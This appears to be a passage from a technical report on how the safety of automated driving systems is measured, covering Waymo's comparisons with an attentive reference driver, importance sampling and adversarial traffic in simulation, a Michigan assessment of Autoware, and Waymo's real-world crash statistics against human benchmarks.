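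A collision between vehicles counts as a serious-injury event if the probability of a serious injury is at least 5 percent. The threshold is 10 percent for cyclists, motorcyclists and adult pedestrians. It is 1.5 percent for child pedestrians, because children are more vulnerable and the curves don't take age into account.

Kusano and colleagues report that Waymo's software met the criteria, but they don't give the scores for each group. The scenarios also aren't weighted by how often they occur on the road, so the results can't be used to calculate a crash rate.

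Waymo checked the scenarios against 419 simulated collisions that followed takeovers in road testing. The scenarios didn't cover 106 of them (25 percent), so Waymo added new ones. Nearly half of those 106 collisions involved vehicles leaving parking spots or driveways in ways the engineers hadn't anticipated. The original set already drew on years of testing and large crash databases, so a new developer's first set would probably have larger gaps.

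#### Reconstructed fatal crashes

Scanlon and colleagues applied the same comparison to real fatal crashes, starting with all 107 in Chandler, Arizona, from 2008 to 2017. An outside engineering firm reconstructed 91 of them from police reports, photographs and vehicle data. After the researchers excluded heavy vehicles, roads outside Waymo's operational design domain and other unsuitable cases, 72 crashes remained. The simulated Waymo car replaced the initiator in 52 runs and the responder in 39.

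The software avoided a crash in all 52 simulations in which it replaced the driver who initiated the original crash. It didn't repeat human errors such as running a red light, but these simulations can't rule out errors that only software would make, because humans caused all the original crashes.

In three of the 39 responder runs, another vehicle hit the Waymo car from behind. In 20 others, the car avoided the crash without urgent braking or swerving, for example by slowing down early. The remaining 16 runs became conflicts, and in each of them NIEON also took over from the same position and speed.

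| Result in the 16 conflicts | Waymo's ADS | NIEON |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions prevented | 12 | 10 |
| Reduction in serious-injury risk | 93% | 84% |

The injury figure compares the simulated crashes with the originals:

risk reduction = 1 − (sum of serious-injury probabilities in simulation / sum in the original crashes)

The ADS therefore left 7 percent of the original risk, less than half of NIEON's 16 percent. A difference of two collisions in 16 conflicts could easily be due to chance. But the ADS had a lower injury risk in all six crashes that NIEON didn't prevent, mainly because it responded earlier. All six involved another vehicle turning left across the car's path, and in three of them NIEON hadn't started to brake or swerve before the impact.

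### Is an attentive human the right standard?

NIEON is a higher standard than the average driver, since everyone looks away from the road sometimes. Many drivers in fatal crashes are drunk, tired or distracted. A fleet that always responded as well as NIEON would probably have fewer serious crashes than human drivers in the same conflicts.

The NIEON standard may be too low for a machine, however. An ADS can watch in every direction at once and brake without having to move a foot to the pedal, so it should be able to avoid some crashes that an attentive human couldn't. Treating every crash that NIEON can't prevent as unavoidable would excuse an ADS for failing to avoid these. Waymo describes its targets as a minimum and says it makes them stricter over time.

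A release can also pass the test despite hitting a pedestrian whom any attentive driver would have avoided, as long as it avoids enough other collisions in the same group. Kusano and colleagues consider it impractical to beat NIEON in every scenario, partly because NIEON is scored on the best of three maneuvers. They also limit the number of scenarios that NIEON handles easily, because these do little to distinguish good responses from poor ones. The test is therefore unlikely to find rare errors in ordinary situations, and Waymo relies on other methods to find those.

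#### When the ADS starts the conflict

NIEON takes over only after a conflict has begun, starting at the ADS's position and speed. Suppose an ADS drives past a row of parked vans at 30 mph where a careful driver would have slowed to 20, and a child runs out. If both the ADS and NIEON hit the child, they score the same, even though the ADS's mistake was driving too fast before the conflict began.

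The reference driver can also change when the software does. One Waymo release started braking for certain pedestrians whom the previous release had passed closely, which led to more simulated collisions. NIEON inherited the new behavior and had more collisions too, so the release did only one collision worse relative to NIEON. Waymo judged the new behavior to be more cautious and kept it. That may have been right, but the comparison with NIEON couldn't show whether it was, because both drivers had changed.

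Waymo's test doesn't cover conflicts in which the ADS stops for no reason and the driver behind has to react. It also doesn't cover rear-end collisions that happen when the ADS brakes hard for a pedestrian. Nuro's method can estimate the risk of an unnecessary stop, but the estimate depends on how well the other person drives. The ADS's stop near the school bus isn't acceptable just because 91.5 percent of drivers would have avoided hitting it, since an attentive human wouldn't have stopped there. Developers therefore also need to count how often the ADS starts conflicts, including those that others resolve.

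Two newer models are meant to assess driving before a conflict begins. *The Field of Safe Motion*, by Johnson, Engström and Victor, tests whether a driver always has an escape route that avoids a collision, given the car's physical limits and what other road users might foreseeably do. A car boxed in between two trucks could fail this test even if no conflict occurs. The result depends on which actions count as foreseeable. If every possible swerve counts, almost no driver in dense traffic has an escape route.

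Waymo (2026) has also introduced ReD, short for Reference Driver, which builds on NIEON. ReD updates its beliefs as the situation develops, chooses its own maneuver instead of being given the best of three, and can slow down in anticipation of danger. Waymo developed it with Delft University of Technology and has released the research code for noncommercial use, which should make outside checks easier. Such checks would be valuable because Waymo has an interest in the result. *Active inference as a unified model of collision avoidance behavior* (2025), a paper on this approach, discloses that the university received Waymo funding for part of the work.

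### Errors in the simulated world

All these comparisons assume that the simulated scene behaves like a real one. The most common problem arises when the simulated car departs from the recorded car's path, which Roy-Singh and colleagues call pose divergence. If the ADS is five meters behind the original car's position, a driver who safely changed lanes in front of that car may now appear to steer straight into the ADS. The ADS might then fail the test because of a maneuver that no real driver would have made.

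*Jev with Foresight* (2026) measured a similar error in software that plans a car's driving. When the software treated the speed of the car behind as constant, it classified slowing down as a rear-end danger in 36 percent of decisions after a request to stop. The figure was 9 percent when the software used a model that predicted how the other driver would react. The study was about planning rather than safety evaluation, but a replay with fixed traffic also leaves out other drivers' reactions.

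A simulation with reactive drivers will understate the danger of the ADS's mistakes if those drivers are too alert, and will make good driving look dangerous if they are too slow. These errors can remain even when the model's average behavior is realistic. Nuro found that its model overestimated the injury risk for some cyclists because the simulated cyclists could brake but not steer around the car.

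Some newer simulators use world models, neural networks that generate how a scene might continue. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) tested one on accident videos cut half a second before impact. The model generated a collision in 86 percent of the continuations. It also generated collisions when continuing routine clips, in 8 percent of continuations for clips from the same collection and at most 1 percent for clips from an ordinary driving dataset. Even 1 percent would be too high for estimating crash rates, because false collisions would far outnumber real ones.

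Sensor data can also introduce error. Recorded data shows the scene from the original car's path, so it becomes less accurate as the simulated car moves away from that path. A pedestrian hidden from the original car might be visible from the new position, or vice versa. A simulator can generate sensor data for any position, but the data is realistic only if it reproduces the range, noise and blind spots of the real sensors. Kusano and colleagues found that an ADS's performance depends heavily on how realistic this data is.

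Waymo mostly builds its scenarios from sensor data recorded on a test track and uses fully simulated data where recording would be dangerous or impractical. Before each new driverless service begins, Waymo also repeats about 70 scenarios on a track, using the same software and soft dummies for pedestrians and cyclists. The simulation passes if it produces at least as many collisions as the track tests and if, in most runs, the simulated car is level with or ahead of the real one.

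This is a sensible check against optimism, but the totals could agree even if the collisions occurred in different scenarios, and dummies can't test high-speed conflicts between vehicles. The check also covers only conditions the engineers thought to stage. If an unusual load on a truck causes errors in the real lidar data, but the simulator represents the truck as a plain box, the simulated ADS will brake in time for a truck the real one might not detect.

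## How simulated tests make dangerous events more frequent

Replays of recorded conflicts test an ADS only against dangers that someone has already encountered. Simulated traffic can produce new ones, because conflicts arise from decisions the simulated drivers make during the test. But if those drivers behave like real people, crashes will be about as rare in the simulator as on the road. Testers therefore alter the traffic to make dangerous events more frequent. Some do this to find failures, and others to estimate how often the ADS would fail in unaltered traffic. A method that finds many failures may not provide that estimate.

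### Searching for failures

In adversarial search, software controls the other road users and searches for behavior that makes the ADS crash. Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, trained a neural network to control the eight vehicles nearest to a simulated automated car on a highway. Ten times a second, the network could make each vehicle change lanes or set its acceleration to one of 31 values. It learned through reinforcement learning, adjusting itself by trial and error to earn more reward. It received 20 points for a crash and none for any other outcome.

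In one of the resulting crashes, a vehicle cut in from the front right, another moved over from behind and a third accelerated, boxing the car in. An engineer could study that crash to see whether the car should have kept an escape route open. But human drivers would hardly ever coordinate like this, and nothing in the network's training favored plausible crashes.

Adaptive stress testing deals with part of this problem. It also gives the search a higher reward when the other road users' actions are more probable, typically by adding the logarithms of their probabilities. Maximizing this sum also maximizes the product of the probabilities, so the search looks for the most likely way for the ADS to fail. The result helps engineers decide what to fix first, but it doesn't give a failure rate, because that requires summing the probabilities of every possible failure and the search returns only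 a few of them.

Another approach is to learn the attackers' behavior from human drivers. *Adversarial Safety-Critical Scenario Generation using Naturalistic Human Driving Priors* (2024) first trains a model to imitate recorded driving, then adjusts it to create danger, and reports a 44 percent efficiency gain over a baseline. *Quantitative Representation of Autonomous Driving Scenario Difficulty Based on Adversarial Policy Search* adds a difficulty setting. At 0.2, the other vehicles change speed smoothly and barely affect the car under test. They drive more aggressively at higher settings. Both methods can make individual maneuvers look human, but a maneuver that a person might make once in a million miles can still appear in every test.

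### Importance sampling

Importance sampling makes dangerous situations more frequent and then corrects for having done so. Let x stand for everything the other road users do in one test, P(x) for its natural probability, and P(crash | x) for the probability that the ADS then crashes. The natural crash rate per test is

crash rate = Σ P(crash | x) × P(x)

where the sum runs over all possible tests. Ordinary simulation draws tests with their natural probabilities and counts the crashes. Suppose the tester instead draws them with other probabilities, q(x). Multiplying and dividing by q(x) leaves the sum unchanged:

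crash rate = Σ P(crash | x) × [P(x) / q(x)] × q(x)

This is now an average over tests drawn from q, in which each crash counts with a weight of P(x)/q(x). After N tests, the estimate is

estimated crash rate = (sum of the weights of the tests that crashed) / N

If the tester makes a situation a thousand times more frequent than it naturally is, a crash in it counts as a thousandth of a crash. The estimate is unbiased, meaning correct on average, as long as q(x) is above zero for every situation x that could naturally lead to a crash.

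*A behavior driven approach for sampling rare event situations for autonomous vehicles* (Sarkar and Czarnecki, 2019) describes the ideal q, which would draw only situations that end in a crash, in proportion to their natural probabilities. Every test would then end in a crash and carry the same weight, equal to the crash rate, so a single test would give the exact rate. Nobody can construct this q without already knowing the crash rate, but testers can try to approximate it. Sarkar and Czarnecki did so for cut-ins by searching for the driving style most likely to cause danger, such as cutting in fast and close. Their method was about 10,000 times faster than ordinary sampling.

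#### A worked example

Suppose dangerous cut-ins occur in one of every 10,000 encounters with other vehicles, and the ADS crashes in 1 percent of those cut-ins. Its crash rate from cut-ins is then one per million encounters. By the square-root rule for counts, estimating this rate with a standard error of 10 percent requires about 100 crashes. The table compares ordinary sampling with a test in which half the encounters are dangerous cut-ins.

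| | Ordinary sampling | Cut-in in half of tests |
|---|---|---|
| Tests with a dangerous cut-in | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 2 |
| Tests with a crash | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 200 |
| Weight of each crash | 1 | 0.0002 |
| Tests needed for 100 crashes | 100 million | 20,000 |

The weight is the natural probability of the cut-in, 0.0001, divided by its probability in the tests, 0.5, which gives 0.0002. After 20,000 tests, the 100 crashes have a total weight of 0.02. Dividing that by 20,000 gives the correct rate of one crash per million encounters. This takes 5,000 times fewer tests.

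Suppose the software also has an unforeseen flaw that causes a crash in one of every million ordinary encounters. The true crash rate is then two per million. Of the 20,000 tests, 10,000 are ordinary encounters, so the expected number of crashes from the flaw is 0.01. There is a 99 percent chance that the flaw will cause no crashes in the tests, and the estimated rate will then be one crash per million, half the true rate. The calculated standard error will still be about 10 percent, because it reflects only the variation among crashes that occurred.

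In the other 1 percent of cases, the flaw causes a crash with a weight of about 2, and the estimate jumps to about 50 times the true rate. The method is unbiased, meaning that its estimates average out to the true rate over many repetitions. But a company that runs the test once will almost certainly get an estimate that is too low.

Even with importance sampling, estimating the combined rate with a standard error of 10 percent would take about 50 million tests, no fewer than ordinary sampling would need. Importance sampling greatly speeds up the measurement of failures in rare situations the tester has anticipated, but not of rare errors in ordinary situations, unless the tester has some idea where to look.

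A tester can at least report this uncertainty. If 10,000 ordinary encounters produce no crashes, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3 in 10,000 on the crash rate in such encounters, which is 300 times the reported estimate.

### Mostly natural traffic with one challenger

Importance sampling is harder to apply to a whole trip than to a single cut-in because dozens of vehicles make decisions every second. The weight of a trip is the product of the weights of all the altered decisions. If a tester alters many of them, a few trips can carry most of the total weight, which makes the estimate unstable. Liu and Feng point out that the variance can grow exponentially with the number of variables, which is why most earlier uses of importance sampling were limited to short scenes with few vehicles.

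Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021), in *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*, altered few decisions. In their simulated highway traffic, almost every vehicle drives naturally, and at most one at a time challenges the ADS. They justify this with US figures for 2018, when crashes involving only one or two vehicles accounted for about 91.5 percent of fatal crash injuries.

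The natural traffic is based on recordings of highway driving in Michigan, in daylight and on dry roads. For each combination of speeds and gaps, the researchers counted how often drivers changed lanes or chose each rate of acceleration. Each simulated driver picks a maneuver every second, with probabilities equal to those frequencies.

The software then scores the danger of each maneuver u that a nearby vehicle could make in situation s:

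criticality = P(u | s) × P(crash | s, u)

Braking hard directly in front of the ADS may have a high score. A maneuver scores zero if no driver would make it or if it couldn't cause a crash. The tester doesn't know how the ADS will react, so the software estimates the probability of a crash using a simple driver model, called a surrogate model, in place of the ADS.

Next, the software adds up each vehicle's scores. If any total is above a threshold, such as zero, the vehicle with the highest total becomes the challenger. It chooses its maneuver with probability

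q(u | s) = ε × P(u | s) + (1 − ε) × criticality of u / total criticality of the vehicle

where ε is between 0 and 1. With probability ε the challenger drives naturally, and otherwise it picks a dangerous maneuver in proportion to its criticality.

Suppose a driver beside the ADS has a 0.1 percent chance of cutting in and otherwise stays in lane. The surrogate predicts a crash in 10 percent of cut-ins and no crashes when the driver stays in lane, so the cut-in has all the criticality. If ε is 0.5, the driver cuts in with a probability of just over 50 percent. A cut-in then has a weight of about 0.002, and staying in lane has a weight of 2.

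The first term of the formula protects against errors in the surrogate. If the real ADS would sometimes swerve into a driver who stayed in lane, that crash can still happen in the tests. Without the term, a driver chosen as the challenger would never stay in lane, so no number of tests would reveal the problem.

#### A missing term

The 2026 Michigan assessment uses this method, and Liu and colleagues describe the same weighted average. But their printed formula includes only the criticality term, and they set ε to 3,000. They describe this value as consistent with the 2021 paper, but it can't be right, because the probabilities would add up to 3,000 instead of 1. Feng and colleagues tested values of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5.

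The likely explanation is in an earlier version of the assessment, from May 2025, in which Liu and colleagues multiply the probability of each predicted collision type by 3,000 and cap the result at 0.1 for collisions at intersections and 0.01 elsewhere. These caps would normally leave most of the probability for natural driving. If the software works this way, the estimate can still be unbiased, and the mistake is in the written formula rather than the tests.

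#### How much faster it is

In 2021, Feng and colleagues applied the method to two simulated automated drivers, one built from standard traffic models and the other trained by reinforcement learning. Each test covered 400 meters of highway. The table shows how many tests were needed to estimate the crash rate to within 30 percent, with 90 percent confidence.

| Driver under test | Natural traffic | With a challenger | Reduction |
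|---|---|---|---|
| Standard traffic models | 44 million | 87,000 | About 500 times |
| Reinforcement learning | 141 million | 23,000 | About 6,000 times |

The software had altered fewer than 2 percent of the maneuvers near the car. The surrogate was built from the same standard models as the driver whose testing sped up less, so the surrogate evidently doesn't need to match the ADS closely. The other driver's larger gain came partly from its lower crash rate, which made ordinary testing slower. Neither driver had to detect anything with sensors, so these results apply only to driving decisions.

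### Dense reinforcement learning

The 2021 method used a fixed ε. *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* replaced it with a neural network that learned how often the challenger should attack in each situation. In a comparison on the simpler task of causing crashes, a network trained on all the data made no progress because of the curse of rarity. The researchers therefore kept only the moments when the other vehicles' actions could affect the risk of a crash, and joined them together. This removed more than 99 percent of the time steps in that comparison.

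On a simulated two-lane highway, the evaluation took an average of 91,000 tests with the trained traffic and 190 million with natural traffic, about 2,000 times as many. The team also drove a real car around two test tracks among virtual vehicles. Those evaluations took 156 and 117 tests, compared with more than 20 million each in natural traffic, and are the source of the widely reported claim that the method is up to 100,000 times faster. But the researchers used a simplified traffic model on the tracks to keep the number of laps manageable, so that figure isn't directly comparable with the results from the simulated highway.

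Feng and colleagues also encountered the problem of unforeseen crashes. When the network collected its own training data, it underestimated the crash rate because it never learned that a maneuver could lead to a crash if it hadn't tried that maneuver. Training could even teach it to avoid crashes that were hard to measure. The researchers solved this by collecting the data with a fixed rule that made the challenger attack 1 percent of the time and otherwise drive naturally.

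They checked the results against 234 million tests in natural traffic, and the rates of each crash type agreed within the margin of error. At the reported crash rate, those tests would have included only about 37 crashes, so the comparison could have missed a fairly large error in the rate of any one type.

Michigan Engineering (2023) quoted Shuo Feng, the lead researcher, as saying the technique would "unlock the potential of AI" for validating safety-critical systems. The group's 2026 assessment cites this work as one basis for its test traffic, but its formula for the challenger's maneuvers comes from the 2021 paper.

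### The Michigan assessment

In October 2026, Liu and colleagues reported the results of applying their two tests to Autoware.Universe, an open-source Level 4 system. They did most of the work in a simulation of Mcity, the University of Michigan's test track, which has roundabouts, traffic lights and a stretch of urban arterial road. The conditions were easy, with daylight, dry weather and a 30 mph speed limit. The simulator also gave the software the true positions of other road users, so perception errors did not affect the results.

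#### The Behavioral Competency Test

One of the tests, the Behavioral Competency Test, works like a driving exam. It has 783 cases across 14 tasks, such as responding to a vehicle that cuts in. To choose the cases, the team calculated how hard the car would have to brake to avoid a collision and compared this with recorded human braking. They left out trivial and impossible cases and sampled the hardest of the rest most densely. The software drove each case three times and failed the whole task if any run ended in a collision.

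Autoware passed six tasks: responding to cut-ins, following another vehicle, responding to a vehicle drifting over from the next lane, stopping for pedestrians at crosswalks, passing a stopped vehicle that partly blocked the lane, and obeying traffic lights. It failed the eight below.

| Task | Runs | Runs with a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian crosses away from a crosswalk | 99 | 79% |
| Oncoming vehicle drifts into the lane | 153 | 71% |
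| Left-turning vehicle crosses the car's path | 297 | 56% |
| Vehicle merges into a roundabout | 222 | 46% |
| The car turns right | 111 | 32% |
| The car merges into a roundabout | 120 | 7% |
| Vehicle turns right into the car's path | 216 | 3% |
| The car turns left across traffic | 273 | 3% |

Some failures had simple causes. In one case from the 2025 version, a pedestrian stepped out 14.7 meters ahead, which should have been easy to handle. The software didn't brake until the car was very close, and then braked at no more than 2.5 m/s², about half the deceleration that the 100-Car study treated as an emergency maneuver.

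A strict pass mark catches rare failures but hides large differences between tasks. The software failed the left turn across traffic because it collided in seven of 273 runs. It ran each case three times, and seven isn't a multiple of three, so at least one case must have ended in a collision on some runs but not others. A single run per case might therefore have produced a pass.

The 2025 version also reported six passes, but four verdicts differed: the software failed cut-ins and same-direction drifting, and passed the left turn and the roundabout merge. A pass or fail on one task may therefore depend on details such as the choice of cases, and the overall count of six is less stable than it looks.

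Liu and colleagues aim for 95 percent confidence in each pass. This depends on the assumption that software that handles one case will also handle similar ones. In the cut-in example, they set the probability that no failure is hidden near a passed case to 1. The confidence level then describes how much of the range the cases cover, and doesn't account for isolated failures between them, although their other test found one.

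#### The Driving Intelligence Test

The Driving Intelligence Test places the ADS in continuous traffic and uses the challenger method to make dangerous events more frequent. Autoware drove about 3,500 simulated runs of a route through Mcity, each ending when Autoware finished the route or crashed. After reweighting, Liu and colleagues estimated 3.01 crashes per 1,000 miles, about 1,000 times the human rate they used, which was 0.003 per 1,000 miles.

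The laps also revealed failures that the team hadn't been looking for. In a small roundabout, the software changed its path to avoid a vehicle that was edging in, then got stuck. This happened only when the two vehicles were in particular positions relative to each other. The Autoware developers fixed the bug after the team reported it.

In other laps, Autoware had the right of way and didn't slow down for aggressive drivers until they were already in its path, which caused several crashes. It also stopped in the middle of an intersection to yield to a car facing a red light, because its software didn't account for traffic lights and predicted that the car would keep going.

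Ordinary measurement error cannot explain a gap of 1,000 times, although the exact ratio is uncertain. The simulator counted collisions below 5 mph, many of which would never appear in official crash records. On the other hand, the 2025 version excluded laps in which the software got stuck, even though a car that stops in a roundabout endangers others. Accurate object positions also made driving easier than it would be on a road.

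These results provide little evidence about commercial robotaxis, which the team didn't test, and don't show that the method can measure a very low crash rate. At Autoware's rate of three crashes per 1,000 miles, ordinary simulation would produce 100 crashes in about 33,000 miles, so Autoware hardly needed accelerated testing. An ADS that matched the human rate would need 33 million miles for the same number of crashes. Acceleration would matter for a system that safe, but an unforeseen failure could also make up most of its remaining risk.

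#### Tests on a real track

The team also ran a small trial at Mcity to show that the tests work with real cars. A Tesla Model 3 running version 12.5.5 of Full Self-Driving, a driver-assistance system, faced a left-turning dummy car in five cases and a dummy child crossing the road in five others. It stopped in time in all ten. This is weak evidence of the Tesla's reliability, because a car that failed a quarter of such cases would still have about a 6 percent chance of passing all ten. But the trial shows that outsiders can test a commercial car without access to its software.

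For the Driving Intelligence Test, a Lincoln MKZ running Autoware drove on the empty track while the computer surrounded it with virtual traffic. The team again bypassed perception. In one lap, a virtual car ran a red light, and the Lincoln slowed down but still hit it. Liu and colleagues say the crashes on the track were consistent with those in the simulation, but they don't report a separate crash rate for the track.

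### Does matching crash statistics validate the traffic?

Importance sampling at best recovers the crash rate in the simulated traffic. How close this is to the rate on real roads depends on how realistically the simulated drivers behave. Drivers in standard traffic models are designed to avoid crashes, so Liu and colleagues added human error. At each moment, a simulated driver has a small probability of ignoring one of the six nearest vehicles for a while. This can lead to, for example, a dangerous cut-in or a failure to yield.

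The team then adjusted the probabilities of different errors until the mix of crashes resembled local records. In the finished simulation, human drivers had 2.93 crashes per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan's records from 2016 to 2021. The mix of crash types and locations was also close to that in Ann Arbor. Liu and colleagues say these results confirm that the simulated traffic is realistic.

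The team tuned the simulation to produce these numbers, so the match shows only that the tuning worked. It isn't evidence that the simulation would predict anything it wasn't tuned to match, and the team had no real data to check the simulation's traffic density, speeds or waiting times at lights.

A more serious problem is that a crash usually takes two failures, one by the initiator and one by the responder, and crash statistics don't show how often each occurs. The table shows two invented kinds of traffic with the same human crash rate, and what would happen in each to an ADS that crashes in 2 percent of dangerous cut-ins.

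| | Careless but alert drivers | Careful but slow drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous cut-ins per million miles | 300 | 30 |
| Share that human responders fail to avoid | 1% | 10% |
| Human crashes per million miles | 3 | 3 |
| ADS crashes per million miles | 6 | 0.6 |

Both simulations match the crash records perfectly, but the ADS is twice as dangerous as a human driver in one and five times safer in the other. Counting near misses would distinguish them, since one has ten times as many dangerous cut-ins as the other. Comparing simulated near misses with those at real intersections would therefore be a better check than matching the crash rate more closely. Another good check would be to tune the simulation on some intersections and predict the crashes at others.

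The type of driver error simulated also matters. Liu and colleagues cite research that attributes 41 percent of crashes to drivers failing to notice something and 33 percent to poor decisions, such as driving too fast, but the drivers in their simulation err mainly by ignoring another vehicle. Speeding and distracted drivers might cause the same number of crashes at an intersection, but a speeding driver gives an ADS less time to respond.

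None of this changes the finding that Autoware drove far worse than people do, because even a tenfold error in the simulated traffic would leave it about 100 times worse. But an error that large would make the test useless for deciding whether a good ADS is slightly safer or slightly more dangerous than a human driver.

### Learned traffic and generated scenes

Simulators built with neural networks need fewer hand-written rules. Learned traffic models are trained on recorded driving and generate each road user's next movement, while sensor simulators generate the camera images or lidar readings that the car would receive. Liu and colleagues say that two NVIDIA products, Omniverse and Cosmos, could add realistic sensor data to their tests. They also say that reproducing human driving accurately over long periods is still a major challenge.

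Learned models can reproduce common behavior well but still be wrong about crashes, because their training data contains few of them. The traffic model tested at the Leeds intersections had this problem. The world model tested on accident videos also produced too many crashes, adding collisions to as many as 1 percent of ordinary clips. If each clip covered ten seconds at 30 mph, that would be a false collision every eight miles, while the human drivers in Michigan's records crashed about once every 330,000 miles.

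Such a model must be more accurate for importance sampling than for finding failures, because the weights depend on the natural probability of each maneuver. If the model makes dangerous cut-ins ten times too likely, the estimated rate of crashes from cut-ins will be about ten times too high, no matter how many tests the engineers run. Liu and Feng warn that small absolute errors matter when the true probability is around one in a million. An error of one in 100,000 would be too small to notice in a comparison of ordinary driving, but it would be ten times the true probability.

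Some generated scenes have no known probability. An engineer might use a world model to generate a video of a mattress falling off a truck and find that the ADS drives into the mattress. This finding is useful, but the engineer can't convert it into crashes per mile without estimating how often mattresses fall off trucks, perhaps from a random sample of driving logs.

Simulated sensor data also has to cause the same mistakes in perception software that real data would. A generated image can look realistic to a person and still be easier for the software to interpret than a real one. Engineers can check for this directly by recording a real scene, generating a copy of it and comparing what the software detects in each. They would need to do this separately for rare objects, since a simulator could pass on thousands of ordinary cars and fail on an overturned trailer. Engineers want to simulate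 overturned trailers because they are rare, but that also means there are few real recordings to use for the comparison.

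## What the crash records of driverless fleets show

A crash rate from simulation is only as realistic as the simulated drivers. Driverless fleets now have crash records from real traffic, which avoid that problem. To judge those records, analysts need a human benchmark, an estimate of how often human drivers would have crashed in comparable driving. This is difficult to estimate because robotaxis and people drive in different places, and robotaxi companies report crashes that human drivers would leave unreported.

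### Building a human benchmark

Waymo estimates the human crash rate from police crash records and official estimates of miles driven in the counties where it operates, counting only passenger vehicles and leaving out freeways. A county average would still be too low if robotaxis spend most of their time in crowded districts, where crashes are more common. Waymo therefore divides each area into small cells and weights each cell's human crash rate by the miles its own cars drove there.

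Suppose human drivers crash six times per million miles downtown and twice in the suburbs. If a quarter of all traffic is downtown, the county average is three. But if robotaxis drive three-quarters of their miles downtown, the right benchmark for them is five.

The official mileage figures are annual averages, so Waymo can't adjust its benchmark for time of day. Its cars do a larger share of their driving late at night, when people crash more. *Do time of day and day of week matter*, a study that Waymo published, estimates that human drivers who drove in the same places and at the same times as the fleet would crash 1.41 to 1.71 times as often as the overall population. Leaving out time of day therefore probably makes Waymo's cars look somewhat worse than they are.

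#### Crashes and crashed vehicles

In an example from Waymo, two human drivers each travel 100 miles and then collide with each other. Together they have had one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has been in one crash in 100 miles. A robotaxi that crashes after 100 miles has the same record as either driver. An analyst who compared its one crash per 100 miles with the combined human rate of one per 200 would wrongly conclude that the robotaxi was twice as dangerous.

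A fair comparison between driverless fleets and human drivers counts crashed vehicles for both. In 2022, US police recorded 1.9 crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles.

#### What companies and people report

Since 2021, a Standing General Order from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required companies to report crashes involving automated cars. At first, they had to report almost any contact. In 41 percent of the collisions Waymo has reported, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, both vehicles' velocities changed by less than 1 mph.

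NHTSA raised the property damage threshold for reporting crashes partway through June 2025, so the number of reports could fall from then on even if the cars drove no differently. Waymo (2025) used federal files from both versions of the reporting order to extend its data through the end of June.

Human drivers report far fewer of their crashes than driverless fleets do. NHTSA estimates that police never hear about 60 percent of their crashes with only property damage and about 32 percent of those with injuries. Waymo corrects its injury benchmark for this by dividing the police-reported figure by 0.68. Without the correction, its reduction in injury crashes would be 74 percent instead of 82 percent. The 32 percent is a national estimate, and the true figure may differ from city to city.

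Analysts can avoid much of this uncertainty by counting outcomes that people are more likely to report, such as serious injuries and airbag deployments. Towing is a poor substitute because companies often tow an automated car that can't resume driving itself, even if the damage is slight. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found 791 crashes in which only the automated car was towed, and 159 in which the other vehicle was.

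Another advantage of airbag counts is that Waymo's airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car. Jang found that 52 percent of crashed driverless cars had nobody inside, so fewer people were there to be hurt. Among crashes serious enough to compare, 66 percent of human-driven cars' crashes caused an injury, compared with 28 percent of driverless cars' crashes and 44 percent of those in which the driverless car had passengers.

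### Waymo's record through June 2026

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million rider-only miles, meaning miles with no human driver in the vehicle, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo gives the percentage reduction for each outcome and the number of crashes avoided. From these we can work out the counts:

expected crashes = crashes avoided / reduction = 55 / 0.9482 = 58

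observed crashes = 58 − 55 = 3

| Outcome | Expected at the human rate | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or worse | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |

Waymo's figure of 55 is rounded, but any value that rounds to 55 gives three observed crashes. The city figures imply that two were in the San Francisco area and one in Phoenix.

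With only three crashes, chance could have affected the count considerably. The exact 95 percent Poisson interval runs from 0.62 to 8.77 crashes. A fleet would have three or fewer crashes only 2.5 percent of the time if the true average were 8.77, and three or more only 2.5 percent of the time if it were 0.62. Dividing these limits by 58 gives about 1 and 15 percent, which corresponds to a reduction of between 85 and 99 percent.

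That interval treats the 58 as exact, which it isn't. But the benchmark would have to be more than six times too high for the upper limit of 8.77 to reach the human rate. The results for individual cities are less certain. The cars still have no serious crashes in Atlanta, but the benchmark now predicts only 1.9 there, too few to show that the cars are safer.

The count of three serious crashes may also be too low. A crash counts as serious only if a police report rates an injury as incapacitating or fatal, and Waymo marks the outcome as unknown until it obtains the report. In June 2026, a speeding SUV hit a stopped Waymo car in Scottsdale, near Phoenix, and an ambulance took the SUV's driver to the hospital with serious injuries, according to *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash*, an entry in The Machine Record's incident registry. Waymo's published figures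 through March already imply three serious crashes, so the Scottsdale crash is apparently not among them. Adding it would make the reduction 93 percent.

### Fatal crashes

Waymo doesn't report fatal crashes separately, because it hasn't driven enough miles for a statistically significant comparison. Public sources describe two fatal crashes involving its driverless cars through June 2026. Humanoid Liability's *Waymo 2025 incident tracker* lists one in San Francisco in January 2025. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* describes the other, from September 2025. A motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car that was turning into a parking lot and was thrown into the path of another car.

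There is no complete official list of fatal crashes involving driverless cars. But Waymo has recorded three crashes in its category of serious injury or worse, which includes deaths, so at most three of its crashes can have been fatal unless a police report is still missing.

Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by auto insurers, counted 4,895 human-driven vehicles in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles in four of Waymo's cities, excluding freeways (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026, *Rise of the machines*). That is 2.2 per 100 million miles, about double the national death rate used earlier, partly because it counts every vehicle in each fatal crash. As a rough benchmark, human drivers at that rate would have been in about six fatal crashes over Waymo's 271 million miles.

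Two fatal crashes instead of six is a 67 percent reduction. But the 95 percent interval for a count of two runs from 0.24 to 7.22, so the true figure could be anywhere from 96 percent fewer fatal crashes than human drivers to 21 percent more. One more fatal crash would cut the estimated reduction to 50 percent.

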